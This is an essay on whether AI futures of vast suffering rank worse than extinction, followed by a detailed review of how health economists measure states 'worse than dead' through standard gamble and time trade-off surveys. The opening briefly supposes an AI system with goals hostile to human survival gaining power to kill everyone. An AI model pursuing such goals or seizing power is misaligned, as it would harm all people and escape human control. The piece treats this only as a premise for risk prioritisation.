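# Futures worse than death: how they are measured and how they weigh against extinction in ranking AI risks

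## What it means for a state, a life or a future to be worse than death

Some possible outcomes of advanced artificial intelligence might be worse than human extinction because they would contain so much suffering. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of an outcome with far more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. AI could cause extinction if a system with goals hostile to human survival gained enough power to kill everyone, or if a small group used AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone. It could cause vast suffering if a dictatorship used it to hold power permanently and spread through space, or if companies ran huge numbers of conscious digital minds as tools and ignored how those minds felt. Digital minds come up often in this debate because software is easy to copy. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) reports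 that some researchers therefore expect such minds to make the future either extremely good or extremely bad.

Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two projects. One would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and the other would lower the chance of a future full of suffering by a tenth of a percentage point. The usual way to decide which matters more is to compare their expected values. A project's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A funder who goes by expected value picks the project with the higher sum.

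If extinction has a value of 0 and a good future has a value of 1, the extinction project is worth 0.01, provided that the worlds it saves turn out well. If the suffering future has a value of −k and the other project turns it into a good one, that project is worth 0.001 × (1 + k), and the two projects are worth the same when k is 9. The number k is the badness ratio, which is how far a suffering future lies below extinction divided by how far a good future lies above it. The funder therefore needs to know how much each project shifts the probabilities, what kind of future replaces the one it prevents, and the value of k, which forecasting cannot supply.

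People who write about these priorities often start from a view about k. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *conflicting effects of existential risk mitigation*, assumes that a future of astronomical suffering is much further below extinction in value than a good future is above it, and that work against extinction doesn't change the probability of astronomical suffering. Another post, *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures*, plots possible futures as a probability distribution over their value. It concludes that if very bad futures have a significant chance, working to prevent them seems very valuable whatever the relative odds of extinction and a nice future. That conclusion also depends on how bad the very bad futures are.

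Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule, people should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers both the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Extinction and a future of permanent, extreme suffering therefore both count as failures, and Maxipok cannot rank one against the other. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the rule on a different ground, arguing that many other interventions rival existential risk reduction in expected value.

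Ranking futures worse than death against extinction requires judging how bad existence can be compared with non-existence. Health economists have tried to measure something like this for illness, and they call some states "worse than dead". But that phrase, and the looser "worse than death", can refer to at least four different comparisons, and an answer to one does not apply to the others.

### Four comparisons

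The mildest thing a person can mean by calling a state worse than death is that they would rather not experience the next stretch of time. The psychologists Matt Killingsworth, Lisa Stewart and Joshua Greene asked people at random moments whether they would skip to the end of whatever they were doing, if it still got done and nothing bad followed. Someone making tea, for example, could skip to drinking it. The survey, of 8,500 people, is unpublished, but William MacAskill described it in his book *What We Owe the Future*, and Herbert Lui quotes the description in Fast Company Middle East's *The surprising benefit of learning to resist the urge*. Respondents, who were wealthier and better educated than average, would have skipped about 40% of their lives. Wanting to skip an experience is different from wanting to die. A patient who would skip a root canal still wants the life that comes after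 it, so one very bad hour is weak evidence about whether the remaining years are worth having.

Whether a life is worth continuing depends on everything still to come. Broome's *Should We Value Population?* (2005) defines the benefit to a person of continuing to live as the difference between how good their life as a whole will be if they go on and how good it will be if they die now. Leak's *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?* (2026) gives a numerical example in which death at a given moment has a value of zero. If the rest of the person's life would add up to −100 units of wellbeing, death spares them that and the life is not worth continuing, whereas if it would add up to +100, death deprives them of that wellbeing. The total might be negative for a patient in the last weeks of an illness whose pain no drug controls.

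On the simplest view, the goodness of a life is the sum of what it contains. Whether a life is worth continuing then depends only on the years ahead, because the years already lived are the same whether the person dies now or lives on. So a life that was well worth starting can stop being worth continuing after eighty very good years.

David Benatar, a philosopher who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, would disagree, because he holds that a life not worth continuing is certainly not worth beginning. But he is discussing disabilities, and the inference is much more plausible for a condition that lasts from birth to death than for a bad final month.

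Benatar's main point is that a life can be worth continuing without having been worth starting. His example, which Bayne (2010) quotes in *In Defence of Genethical Parity*, is a missing limb. Most people think that life without a limb is worth continuing, but Benatar claims that most of the same people think it better not to bring into existence somebody who will lack one. On this view, the threshold for a life to be worth starting is higher than the threshold for it to be worth continuing.

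Bayne thinks the same threshold applies to starting a life and to continuing one. A life meets it roughly when there is reason to think that its goods will defeat its harms. He objects that defenders of two thresholds have trouble saying where the higher one lies. If it lies at a "normal" life, a significant number of the world's children may fall below it. If it lies where Benatar puts it, no life that contains any pain is worth starting. Bayne also suspects that people misread their reaction to cases like Benatar's missing limb. A would-be parent who could have either of two children seems to have reason to choose the one likely to be better off, but it doesn't follow that the other child's life would not be worth starting. This weakens Benatar's example a good deal, though Bayne grants that there is something to the intuition behind it.

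David Heyd takes the more radical position that the question makes no sense. He argues that nobody can be better or worse off for having come into existence, since a person who never exists has no level of wellbeing to compare with. Bayne replies that the dead have no level of wellbeing either, so Heyd's reasoning would also imply that death is harmless, which Heyd does not accept.

Leak challenges Benatar's claim that death is usually bad. Benatar makes this claim because death deprives people of future goods and annihilates them, but he also believes that it is better never to have been born and that even the best lives are very poor. If so, Leak argues, death takes away a future that is bad on balance. The goods in that future don't change this, just as one nice meal a week wouldn't make up for walking on hot coals the rest of the time. Leak argues that the appeal to annihilation fails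 too. Leak's objection about deprivation only works against someone who shares Benatar's pessimism about how lives go. A person who thinks most lives contain more good than bad can hold that a life must be better to be worth starting than to be worth continuing, and still think that death is usually a loss.

Broome has a more basic reason to separate whether a life is worth continuing from whether it is worth starting. The first question compares two versions of one person's life, while the second compares two worlds, only one of which contains the person. His book *Weighing Lives* has a chapter on each. *A Life Worth Living* (2004) concerns the level of wellbeing at a given time that makes it just worthwhile for a person to go on living. *The Neutral Level for Existence* (2004) concerns the level of lifetime wellbeing at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. Because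 the first threshold applies to a period and the second to a whole life, deriving the second from the first requires further assumptions.

The remaining comparison is between a populated world and an empty one. Imagine a future with ten billion people who have good lives and one million who live in agony from birth to death. On every view above except Heyd's, none of the million lives was worth starting. Whether the whole future is worse than one with nobody in it depends on whether enough happiness can make up for a given amount of suffering, an idea called offsetting. A negative utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by their suffering alone, would prefer the empty world even if the only suffering in the populated one were a single headache.

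It can seem that a much more common view has the same result. Many people think that adding a miserable life makes the world worse, while adding a happy life makes it no better. (Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry.) Every future generation will include some miserable people, so if the happy ones count for nothing, it looks as though each generation makes things worse. Mogensen shows that this does not follow, with an example of this form:

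| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 5 | does not exist | does not exist |
| World B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| World C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

The numbers are levels of lifetime wellbeing, and a life below zero is not worth living. World B only adds two lives worth living to world A, so by the asymmetry B is not worse than A. World C has the same people as B, but one loses 2 and another gains 4, so C is plausibly better than B. But then A cannot be better than C, because it would also have to be better than B. So someone can accept the asymmetry and still deny that adding a life not worth living, alongside good ones, must make the outcome worse.

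Benatar argues that a life must meet a higher threshold to be worth starting than to be worth continuing. If he is right, a future society could be worse than an empty world even if everyone in it had a life worth continuing and wanted to continue it, because none of those lives was worth starting. The fact that people in a bad situation don't want to die would then be weaker evidence about suffering risks than it appears.

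Human extinction would probably not leave an empty world. Mogensen points out that an engineered pandemic that killed every human would be unlikely to wipe out distantly related animals.

### Being dead and dying

The English word "death" can mean the state of being dead or the event of dying, which causes trouble in surveys. *Drop Dead* (Sampson, Parkin and Devlin, 2020) gives the example of an instruction to imagine ten years in some state of health "followed by death", which most naturally suggests the event but could mean the state. "Immediate death", a common phrase in these surveys, sounds even more like an event. A respondent who rejects it may be thinking of pain, fear or the family at the bedside, none of which is part of being dead. When people rate an illness as worse than dead, it is unclear whether they mean worse than being dead, worse than dying, or simply very severe.

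The difference also affects what a value of zero means. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because all good and evil consist in sensation and the dead have none. In *What is your life worth?*, Broome (2008) rejects the conclusion that dying is therefore no loss to a person. One can agree with Epicurus that being dead contains nothing good or bad, and so give it a value of zero, but still think that dying at thirty is a great loss because of the fifty years that would otherwise have followed.

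Extinction can also be divided into the event and the state afterwards. A war that killed everyone would involve terrible suffering while it lasted. The zero in the funder's calculation above represents only the state afterwards, so a full comparison would have to count the event separately.

### The QALY and the DALY

Health economists combine health and length of life in one measure, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is one year in full health, or a longer time in worse health that people judge equal to it. Full health has a value of 1 and being dead has a value of 0. If a person says they would rather be dead than live in a certain state, that state counts as worse than dead and has a value below 0.

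The scale has had negative values for almost as long as the method has existed. In 1970 Fanshel and Bush published a health index that defined death as the complete absence of function, so nothing could fall below it. Two years later Torrance and colleagues also put dead at zero but allowed negative values for fates "worse than death", if such fates exist. They called the choice of zero arbitrary, and economists still disagree about whether dead should be zero.

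Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, works through what a negative value does. Alice has an illness with a value of −0.1 and will live ten more years on her current treatment. A new treatment would give her twenty years in the same state, at no extra cost. To find the QALYs, multiply years by value:

- current treatment: 10 × (−0.1) = −1
- new treatment: 20 × (−0.1) = −2

Suppose Alice has ten years left to live in a health state valued at −0.1, and a free treatment would give her ten more years in that state. The extra years count as a loss of one quality-adjusted life year (QALY), so a standard economic evaluation would recommend against the treatment. Schneider objects that the −0.1 usually comes from members of the public who imagine her illness, and Alice may be enjoying her life.

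Of the four comparisons, whether life is worth continuing is the closest to a negative QALY value. In the usual surveys, which the next section explains, people make a choice about their own lives, between time in a state of health and an earlier death. They don't judge whether a person who will live in that state should come into existence, or whether a world full of such people would be worse than an empty one.

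The other common measure, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), counts health lost, so its scale is reversed, with full health at 0 and dead at 1. No state can score above 1, so none can count as worse than dead. If Alice's illness had a weight of 0.9, each extra year of life would remove one year lost to death and add 0.9 of a year lost to illness, a net gain of 0.1. At the maximum weight of 1, the gain would be zero. An analyst using DALYs can therefore never find that a longer life was worse for someone, however much pain it contained.

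## How the standard gamble and the time trade-off value states worse than dead

Health economists get most QALY values from interviews in which people compare two imaginary lives. The interviewer changes one of the lives step by step until the person finds both equally good, varying a risk in the standard gamble and a length of life in the time trade-off. A researcher can then set the values of the two lives equal and solve for the value of the health state. In the equations, U is the value of a year in that state, full health is 1 and being dead is 0.

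### The standard gamble

In the ordinary version, a person can either spend ten years in a state of health or take a gamble. The gamble gives ten years in full health with probability p and immediate death with probability 1 − p. At a high p most people would gamble to escape a serious illness, and at a low p they would put up with it. Somewhere in between is a p at which the person has no preference. If they judge gambles by expected value, then at that point

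U = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

A person who would accept at most a 20% risk of death to be cured of an illness gives that illness a value of 0.8.

*A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* (Robinson, Breckons and colleagues, 2025) used this method to value life with seizures from a brain tumour. Its 302 respondents, members of the UK public, saw a table of choices in which the chance of a painless death fell from 100% to 0% in steps of ten percentage points. They gave an average value of 0.504 to life with one seizure a year during which the patient stays aware, and 0.337 to life with at least one seizure a week that impairs awareness.

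No answer to this question can fall below zero, because p is a probability. A person who would rather be dead than live in the state prefers both outcomes of the gamble to the state, and so gambles at any p. Researchers therefore swap the state and death. Being dead becomes the certain option, and the gamble gives full health with probability p and the state with probability 1 − p. Indifference now means

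0 = p × 1 + (1 − p) × U, so U = −p / (1 − p)

| Chance of full health at which the person is indifferent | Value of the state |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.9 | −9 |
| 0.99 | −99 |

A person who is indifferent between death and a gamble with a 20% chance of health and an 80% chance of the state thinks the state is only a little worse than being dead, while someone who needs a 99% chance of health thinks it is terrible. Raising the required chance from 99% to 99.5% lowers the state's value from −99 to −199, and I doubt anybody can tell those two chances apart in an interview.

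For one person, p / (1 − p) corresponds to the badness ratio k. A person with a ratio of 9, the funder's break-even point in the earlier example, would risk the state only if the chance of full health were at least 90%.

Values below zero can also affect the values of much milder states. *Use of Bayesian methods to model the SF-6D health state preference based data* describes a survey for the SF-6D, another health questionnaire, in which respondents compared five states with a gamble between full health and the "pits", the worst state the questionnaire covers. They then valued the pits against death, using whichever version of the gamble fitted their view of it. Suppose someone finds a milder state as good as a 60% chance of full health and a 40% chance of the pits. Its value is 0.6 plus 0.4 times the value of the pits, which comes to 0.52 if the pits are at −0.2 but only 0.2 if they are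 at −1. (The researchers scored negative answers as −p, which stops them from going below −1.)

### The time trade-off

Here the person chooses between ten years in the state and a shorter time, x years, in full health. Both lives end in death. At the point of indifference

x × 1 = 10 × U, so U = x / 10

Someone who finds eight healthy years as good as ten years with the illness gives the illness a value of 0.8. As with the standard gamble, this value can't go below zero, because nobody can live a negative number of years.

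The best-known solution comes from the Measurement and Valuation of Health study, which surveyed the British public in the 1990s. Its interviewers used a board with a slider to show the two lives. For each state, they asked early on whether the respondent would rather live in it for ten years or die immediately. A respondent who chose death moved to a different task, with a different board, and chose between immediate death and ten years that began in the bad state and ended in full health. If the respondent still preferred death, the interviewer lengthened the healthy part and shortened the bad part by the same amount.

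With x healthy years, the bad part lasts 10 − x years. At indifference the whole life is worth the same as being dead, so

(10 − x) × U + x × 1 = 0, so U = −x / (10 − x)

Suppose a respondent is indifferent between dying now and living eight years in the state followed by two in full health. If death is valued at 0, a year in full health at 1 and a year in the state at U, then 8U + 2 = 0, and U is −0.25. The two healthy years offset the eight bad ones, so each bad year cancels a quarter of a healthy year.

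This is the gamble's formula in another form. Dividing the top and bottom of x / (10 − x) by 10 and writing p for x / 10 gives p / (1 − p). The value is −0.25 whether full health takes up 20% of the time in the trade-off or has a 20% probability in the gamble.

People's answers may not match, though. A person who dislikes gambling will ask for a higher p in both versions of the standard gamble, which raises values above zero and lowers values below it. The time trade-off avoids that problem but depends on how people feel about years further in the future.

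The British researchers deliberately put the bad years before the healthy ones. An earlier task by George Torrance, who had helped to invent the time trade-off, used the opposite order. *Protocols for TTO valuations of health states worse than dead* (Tilling, Devlin and Tsuchiya, 2008) explains that respondents might then imagine enjoying the healthy years and committing suicide before the bad ones began, which would make their answers meaningless. Putting the bad years first prevents this. But some of the worst states bring terminal illness to mind, and respondents may not believe that anyone could recover from them to full health.

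The opening question can misclassify a state that someone could bear for a few years but not for ten. That person may choose immediate death over the full ten years, and the researcher will then treat the state as worse than dead, even though its first few years had positive value. Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013) raise this problem of a "maximum endurable time" in *Time trade-off*, their review of the method.

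Most time trade-off studies avoid these difficulties by assuming that every state is better than dead. Tilling and colleagues reviewed 369 studies and found that 333 made this assumption. Only 29 allowed for values below zero, and 27 of those asked about hypothetical states, so negative values come almost entirely from people imagining an illness. Ethical concerns about asking ill people whether they would be better off dead probably explain much of this.

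### Why two tasks may not give one scale

Above zero, the bad state always lasts ten years and one more healthy year always changes the value by 0.1. Below zero, in the British task, the length of the bad state changes with every answer, and the steps are very unequal:

| Years in the state, then in full health | Value | Change if one bad year becomes healthy |
|---|---|---|
| 9, then 1 | −0.11 | −0.14 |
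| 8, then 2 | −0.25 | −0.18 |
| 5, then 5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 2, then 8 | −4 | −5 |

Devlin, Buckingham and colleagues (2010), in *A comparison of alternative variants of the lead and lag time TTO*, count this among the main problems with the task. I think the formula itself is sound. If a year in the state had the same value for a person however long the state lasted, and the person answered without error, both tasks would give values on one scale. The trouble is that real answers contain errors. Being wrong by a year costs 0.1 above zero and can cost 5 near the bottom, so a few careless respondents can pull an average a long way down. The value may also depend on duration, in which case a respondent who settles on one year in the state and another who settles on nine have valued different things. (The steps of three months in the British study allowed values as low as −39, which the researchers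 then rescaled.)

Values also seem to jump around zero. According to Tilling and colleagues, an analysis of the British data by Peep Stalmeier and others found that the differences between neighbouring states just above or below zero were at least twice as large as those between other neighbours. Many answers were exactly zero, but few were close to it. People may really think that states worse than dead are much worse, or they may exaggerate how bad a state is after telling the interviewer that they would choose immediate death over it.

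Most published values are averages over people who did different tasks. Economists then treat an improvement from −0.2 to 0 as equal to one from 0 to 0.2. If the scale uses different units above and below 0, that comparison is wrong, and so is any estimate of how bad a state worse than dead is relative to how good full health is.

### Adding healthy years before or after the state

In the ordinary time trade-off, a respondent can give up only the healthy years on offer, and for a state worse than dead, giving up all of them isn't enough. Robinson and Spencer (2006), in *Exploring challenges to TTO utilities*, avoided this limit by asking people to rank whole lives made up of good health, poor health and death. Other researchers developed the idea into the lead-time time trade-off, which adds healthy years before the state so that the respondent has more time to trade.

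Suppose that one life has ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state, and the other has x healthy years and then death. At indifference

x × 1 = 10 × 1 + 10 × U, so U = (x − 10) / 10

An answer of 13 years gives a value of 0.3, an answer of 10 gives zero and an answer of 5 gives −0.5. Alice's illness, at −0.1, would correspond to an answer of 9 years, meaning that the respondent would give up one healthy year to avoid ten years of the illness. The bad state always lasts ten years, and each year traded changes the value by 0.1. The respondent can move from positive to negative values without being asked about immediate death.

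For other durations, the value is x minus the number of healthy years, all divided by the years in the state. The value is lowest when a respondent gives up everything, making x zero. This minimum is −1 with ten healthy years before ten years in the state, and −5 with five healthy years before one year in the state.

The lag-time version puts the extra healthy years after the state. The equation becomes 10 × U + 10 × 1 = x × 1, which has the same solution. In theory, then, the order makes no difference. That depends on an assumption called additive separability, which means that a year in the state has the same value whatever comes before or after it. (The British task needs this assumption too.)

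*Time to tweak the TTO* (Versteegh, Attema and colleagues, 2013) gives reasons to expect a difference in either direction between the lead-time and lag-time versions. People who care less about later years should mind the state less in the lead-time version, where it is ten years away. But in the lag-time version, the healthy years after the state can look like a cure, which might make the state seem less severe.

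### What the comparison studies found

Most of these studies used the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that describes health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each dimension has three levels in the older version and five in the newer one.

*A uniform Time Trade Off method for states better and worse than dead* (Devlin, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial of lead-time with 109 people in South Yorkshire. Each person valued ten mostly severe states, with 15 healthy years before ten years in the state. The conspicuous cluster of answers at exactly zero in the British data did not appear. For seven of the ten states, the share of people who gave a negative value did not differ significantly from the share in the British study. The new task therefore seems to have removed the break around zero without much changing which side of it people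 chose.

For the worst state, with extreme problems on all five dimensions, 16 people gave up all 15 healthy years. Taken literally, this answer means they would rather die now than have 15 years in full health followed by ten years in that state. Devlin and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been signalling that the state was very bad rather than reporting a quantity. That seems likely to me. If so, we can learn little from the most extreme answers about how far below zero a state lies.

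The same people had ranked the states before doing the trade-off. Almost all of them ranked "dead" below even the worst state, but many then made trades that implied the opposite. They may have revised a gut reaction once they imagined living in the state. They may also have read the ranking as a sequence in time, in which people get sicker and then die. Agreement was reasonable but incomplete in the larger study that followed in 2010, where 70% of the people whose trades put the worst state below zero also said that it was worse than being dead.

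**The length of the lead time.** The 2010 study compared four versions of the task among 207 members of the public, each of whom used two. For the worst state the results were:

| Life that contains the state | Lowest possible value | People with a value above zero | Mean value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 healthy years, then 10 in the state | −2 | 11% | −0.70 |
| 10 healthy years, then 5 in the state | −2 | 14% | −0.68 |
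| 5 healthy years, then 1 in the state | −5 | 11% | −1.77 |
| 5 years in the state, then 10 healthy | −2 | 28% | −0.30 |

The two lead-time versions with a lowest value of −2 gave almost the same mean, although one lasted twice as long. When the lowest possible value was −5, the mean was about two and a half times as far below zero, but the share of people who stayed above zero hardly changed. The design had little effect on whether people thought the worst state worse than dead, but a large effect on how much worse they appeared to think it was. This is the most worrying result in these studies for anyone who wants to estimate k from such numbers.

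The means also leave out people who ran out of healthy years to trade, about a fifth of respondents in each lead-time version. Interviewers offered them more healthy years or a shorter time in the state. Between 3% and 5% in the lead-time versions and 10% in the lag-time version still preferred immediate death whatever the offer. Their answers imply a value of minus infinity, which can't be included in an average.

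Part of the effect is probably framing, with people responding to the amount of time offered as well as to the state. In the version with five healthy years and one bad year, 8% of respondents also gave a negative value to a state whose only problem was moderate anxiety or depression, compared with about 5% in the other two lead-time versions.

A randomised study of 368 people in China had a similar result. In *The effects of lead time and visual aids in TTO valuation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2013) gave some people five healthy years before five years in the state, and others ten healthy years. The mean value across all states was 0.43 with the shorter lead time and 0.35 with the longer. The share of answers at or above zero fell from 87% to 81%. These differences are small and only just statistically significant, but the states were the same in both groups, so a year in them should have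 had the same value.

Studies disagree about whether values are higher when the years in full health come before the state being valued (lead-time) or after it (lag-time). In the 2010 British comparison, lag-time gave higher values for the two severe states. Versteegh and colleagues found the reverse in an online experiment with 5,208 Dutch adults randomly assigned to five versions of the task. With ten years in the state and ten in full health, lead-time values were 0.25 higher on average, and no state had a higher value under lag-time. They concluded that additive separability, the assumption that the value of one period doesn't depend on what comes before or after it, probably fails. The share of answers below zero was 13% in that lead-time version, 24% in the conventional task and 36% in a lag-time version with five years in the state and ten in full health.

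In Argentina, Augustovski, Rey-Ares and colleagues (2013), in *Lead versus lag-time trade-off variants*, randomised people between the two orders and found a significant difference in values for only one of ten states. But the data were so noisy that a real difference could have gone unnoticed. The 387 people in the analysis worked in group sessions, with one interviewer for every ten participants. Depending on the set of states, 41% or 47% of the answers that the researchers checked for logical order were inconsistent, with a plainly worse state valued above a milder one. Just over half of the participants also said that, when valuing poor states, they had considered that a new treatment or relief might come, which would make a state seem less bad than its description.

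Many of the odd results come from people who stopped early. In the Argentine study, the second question for every state compared two lives that were equally good only if the state was as bad as being dead. Answering "about the same" to this question ended the task and gave the state a value of zero. Between 60% and 70% of the zeros came from people who stopped there. Zeros also became more common as people went on. In the lead-time group, they rose from 16% of answers for the first state to 27% for the last.

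The Dutch participants were no more patient. More than 60% of their answers took four steps or fewer, and the worst state had a mean value of 0.04 even in the conventional task. An earlier Dutch study that used face-to-face interviews valued the worst state of the three-level questionnaire at −0.39. The questionnaires differ, so the two values aren't directly comparable. Still, a terrible state can easily appear no worse than being dead simply because people want to finish the survey.

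### The composite time trade-off

These problems led the EuroQol Group, the research network behind the EQ-5D, to combine the ordinary time trade-off with the lead-time version. In the resulting composite time trade-off, every valuation starts with a choice between ten years in the state and up to ten in full health. If the respondent gives up all ten healthy years, the interviewer switches to the lead-time task, which adds ten healthy years before the ten in the state. If x is the number of healthy years the respondent considers equal to the alternative, positive values are x / 10 and negative values are (x − 10) / 10.

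*Introducing the composite time trade-off* (Janssen, Oppe and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of the method in face-to-face interviews with 121 people in Rotterdam. The interviewers used living in a wheelchair as a practice example, then asked respondents to imagine a state so bad that they would prefer to die immediately. Mean values for the ten states ranged from 0.946, for slight mobility problems alone, to −0.104, for extreme problems on four dimensions and moderate problems on the fifth. Nobody gave a value below zero to the mild state that had caused trouble in earlier studies, and the cluster of zeros for that state disappeared. Respondents took a median of seven steps per state, compared with five in the earlier group sessions and four online.

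This is a clear improvement, but the researchers changed the task and the setting at the same time. Most of the improvement may come from having a trained interviewer sit opposite the respondent. Even so, 60% of respondents still found it hard to say where the two lives became equal.

The composite method also loses part of lead-time's appeal, because there are again two tasks and respondents again learn when they have rated a state worse than dead. Unlike the British task, it keeps the state at ten years and makes each traded year worth 0.1 on both sides of zero. Janssen and colleagues argue that a window of 20 years underlies every answer, since any respondent can move on to the second task. That is true of the arithmetic, but I see no reason to think that respondents experience it that way. In the Rotterdam data, answers for severe states clustered at 0 and −1, where respondents run out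 of years to trade in the first and second tasks.

EuroQol adopted the composite method in 2012 as the core of its standard protocol for the five-level questionnaire.

### Finding "dead" with choices

In choice experiments, respondents pick the better of two states instead of searching for a point of indifference. Researchers place the two states close together on a line if 55% prefer the first, and far apart if 90% do. This gives the distances between states but doesn't show where being dead belongs on that line.

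One solution is to include immediate death as an option in some of the choices. Another is to attach a length of life to each state. If people prefer two years in a state to six years in it, extra time there makes a life worse, so the state's value must be negative. Researchers can also take the value of one state from a time trade-off, but their results are then subject to that method's problems.

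Tilling and colleagues describe a simpler proposal, which is to score each person's opinion of a state as 1 if they think it better than dead, 0 if equal and −1 if worse, and take the average. If the shares are 70%, 20% and 10%, the state gets 0.6. But the average doesn't reflect how much better or worse than dead people think the state is, so a state that everyone thinks slightly worse than dead would get the same −1 as one that everyone thinks unbearable.

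*A new method for valuing health* finds where each person places dead among the health states. It first uses a respondent's other answers to rank all 243 states in the three-level EQ-5D. The respondent then chooses between ten years in the worst state and dying now. Those who choose the ten years stop there, and those who choose death are next asked about the state in the middle of their own ranking. Each answer from then on roughly halves the remaining range, so that after five choices in total the boundary lies within 15 or 16 states. Every choice still involves a full ten years, so a person who could bear a state for three years but not for ten may wrongly class it as worse than dead here too.

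## Disputes about the bottom and the zero of the scale

No state of health can be better than full health, so values stop at 1, but they have no natural lower limit. If most respondents find a state bearable and a few find it extremely bad, its average value depends on how low researchers let those few answers go and on where they place zero. Researchers set both the lower limit and the zero point by convention, and they disagree about which conventions to use.

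### How an answer could reach −39

For states worse than dead, interviewers in the British survey of the 1990s changed the times in steps of three months. At the extreme, a respondent could be indifferent between dying now and living three months in the state followed by nine years and nine months in full health. If U is the value of a year in the state, then

0.25 × U + 9.75 × 1 = 0, so U = −39

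Sampson and colleagues calculate the value in months, dividing 117 by −3 to get −39. A respondent who stopped one step earlier, at six months in the state, would have given it −19. The difference is 20 times the distance between being dead and full health.

The analysts shrank the negative answers until the scale ended at about −1. They replaced each negative value v with v / (1 − v), which turns −39 into −39 / 40, or −0.975. The rescaled value is simply the share of the ten years that the respondent would spend in full health, with a minus sign in front:

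| Years in the state, then in full health | Original value | Rescaled value |
|---|---|---|
| 8, then 2 | −0.25 | −0.2 |
| 5, then 5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 2, then 8 | −4 | −0.8 |
| 0.5, then 9.5 | −19 | −0.95 |
| 0.25, then 9.75 | −39 | −0.975 |

(Another way to write the rule is (x / 10) − 1. This is correct only if x is the time in the state. With the healthy years in its place, the most extreme answer would come out at −0.025, almost as good as being dead.)

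Suppose nine people value a state at 0.5 and a tenth values it at −39. The mean is (4.5 − 39) / 10 = −3.45, so the state looks far worse than being dead. Rescaling changes the −39 to −0.975, which raises the mean to (4.5 − 0.975) / 10, or about 0.35, and the state looks clearly better than being dead. The ten people's answers are the same in both cases, so the sign of the mean depends on the analyst's choice of scale.

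The case for rescaling is reasonable. If the tenth person had stopped at six months instead of three, the original mean would have been −1.45 instead of −3.45, and few people can have views about an imaginary illness precise enough to justify that difference. Rescaling stops one hasty answer from outweighing nine careful ones. A little like a vote, it counts a person with very strong feelings for not much more than anybody else.

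But the rescaled numbers no longer fit the choices people made. If the state is worth −0.975, then three months in it followed by 9.75 healthy years adds up to about 9.5 QALYs, but the tenth person told the interviewer that this life was no better than dying at once. An analyst may have good reason to doubt that answer, but the rescaled value doesn't measure it more accurately. Rescaling also caps any badness ratio drawn from such data at 1, since no state can then lie further below zero than full health lies above it.

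Sampson and colleagues suggest that −1 was chosen so that the scale would be as long below zero as above it. Nothing about illness requires that symmetry. A person can coherently think that a day of the worst pain would cancel a week or a year of good health.

### Reading −1 as "−1 or lower"

The newer composite time trade-off needs no rescaling, but its values can't go below −1, which is the value assigned when a respondent gives up all ten of the healthy years that come before the state. A respondent who would have given up another fifty years therefore gets the same value as one who would have stopped at ten.

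Statisticians call an answer like this censored. Similarly, a thermometer that stops at −20 degrees gives the same reading on every colder night. An analyst can take the −1 at face value, which makes the average too high if some of those respondents meant something worse. The analyst can instead treat it as "−1 or lower", and Sampson and colleagues note that the researchers who valued the five-level questionnaire for England did this.

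A common tool for this is the Tobit model, which assumes that each person has an underlying value for the state and that these values follow a bell curve. The model treats an answer above −1 as the underlying value itself, and an answer of −1 as showing only that the underlying value is −1 or lower. Fitting the model means finding the average and spread of the curve that make the full set of answers most likely.

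Suppose half of the respondents give up every healthy year and the rest give answers scattered above −1. Half of a bell curve lies below its average, so the model would put the average at −1. If the underlying values have a standard deviation of 0.8, the plain average of the recorded answers would be about −0.68. The difference comes entirely from the model's assumptions about the unobserved values of the respondents who gave up every healthy year.

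That assumption is reasonable if the respondents at −1 resemble the others and simply had no more years to give up. But if one in ten of them really thought the state was worth −39, the recorded answers would look the same, and the model would miss this because a bell curve has thin tails. The model could also push the average down too far, since some people who give up everything may only want to signal that a state is dreadful, as Devlin and colleagues suspected in South Yorkshire. Treating −1 as a censored value is better than treating it as a measurement, but it cannot show how bad the worst states are for the people who mind them most.

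### Three British value sets

Researchers use answers like these to build a value set, which gives a number to every state that a questionnaire can describe. Three of them show how much depends on the method:

| Value set | Published | States covered | Value of the worst state |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, three levels | 1997 | 243 | −0.594 |
| England, five levels | 2018 | 3,125 | −0.285 |
| UK, five levels | 2026 | 3,125 | −0.567 |

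The first set comes from the survey with the −39 problem, so its −0.594 is an estimate from rescaled answers. It subtracts an amount from 1 for each health problem. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) point out in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* that it also subtracts an extra 0.269 if a person has an extreme problem on at least one dimension. That penalty applies to 211 of the 243 states, and 210 of those 211 have values below 0.5. This helps to explain why the set puts so many states below zero.

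*Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2018) reports the English set, which is based on face-to-face interviews with 996 randomly selected people. Each person did ten time trade-offs and seven choices between pairs of states, and one statistical model combined both kinds of answer. Only 5.1% of the states were rated worse than dead, compared with over a third in the older set. Taken alone, this result would suggest that British opinion about terrible illness had softened a great deal since the 1990s.

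The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to use, declined to adopt it. A quality review and four independent experts had raised concerns about the data and the modelling. NICE added that the survey was one of the first of its kind in the world, and that researchers had since improved the standard protocol and its quality controls. NICE's *Expert advice on EQ-5D-5L* acknowledges that Devlin's team rejected the criticisms and published a defence. The dispute was hard to settle because there is no independent measurement of what the public thinks of a health state against which to check −0.285.

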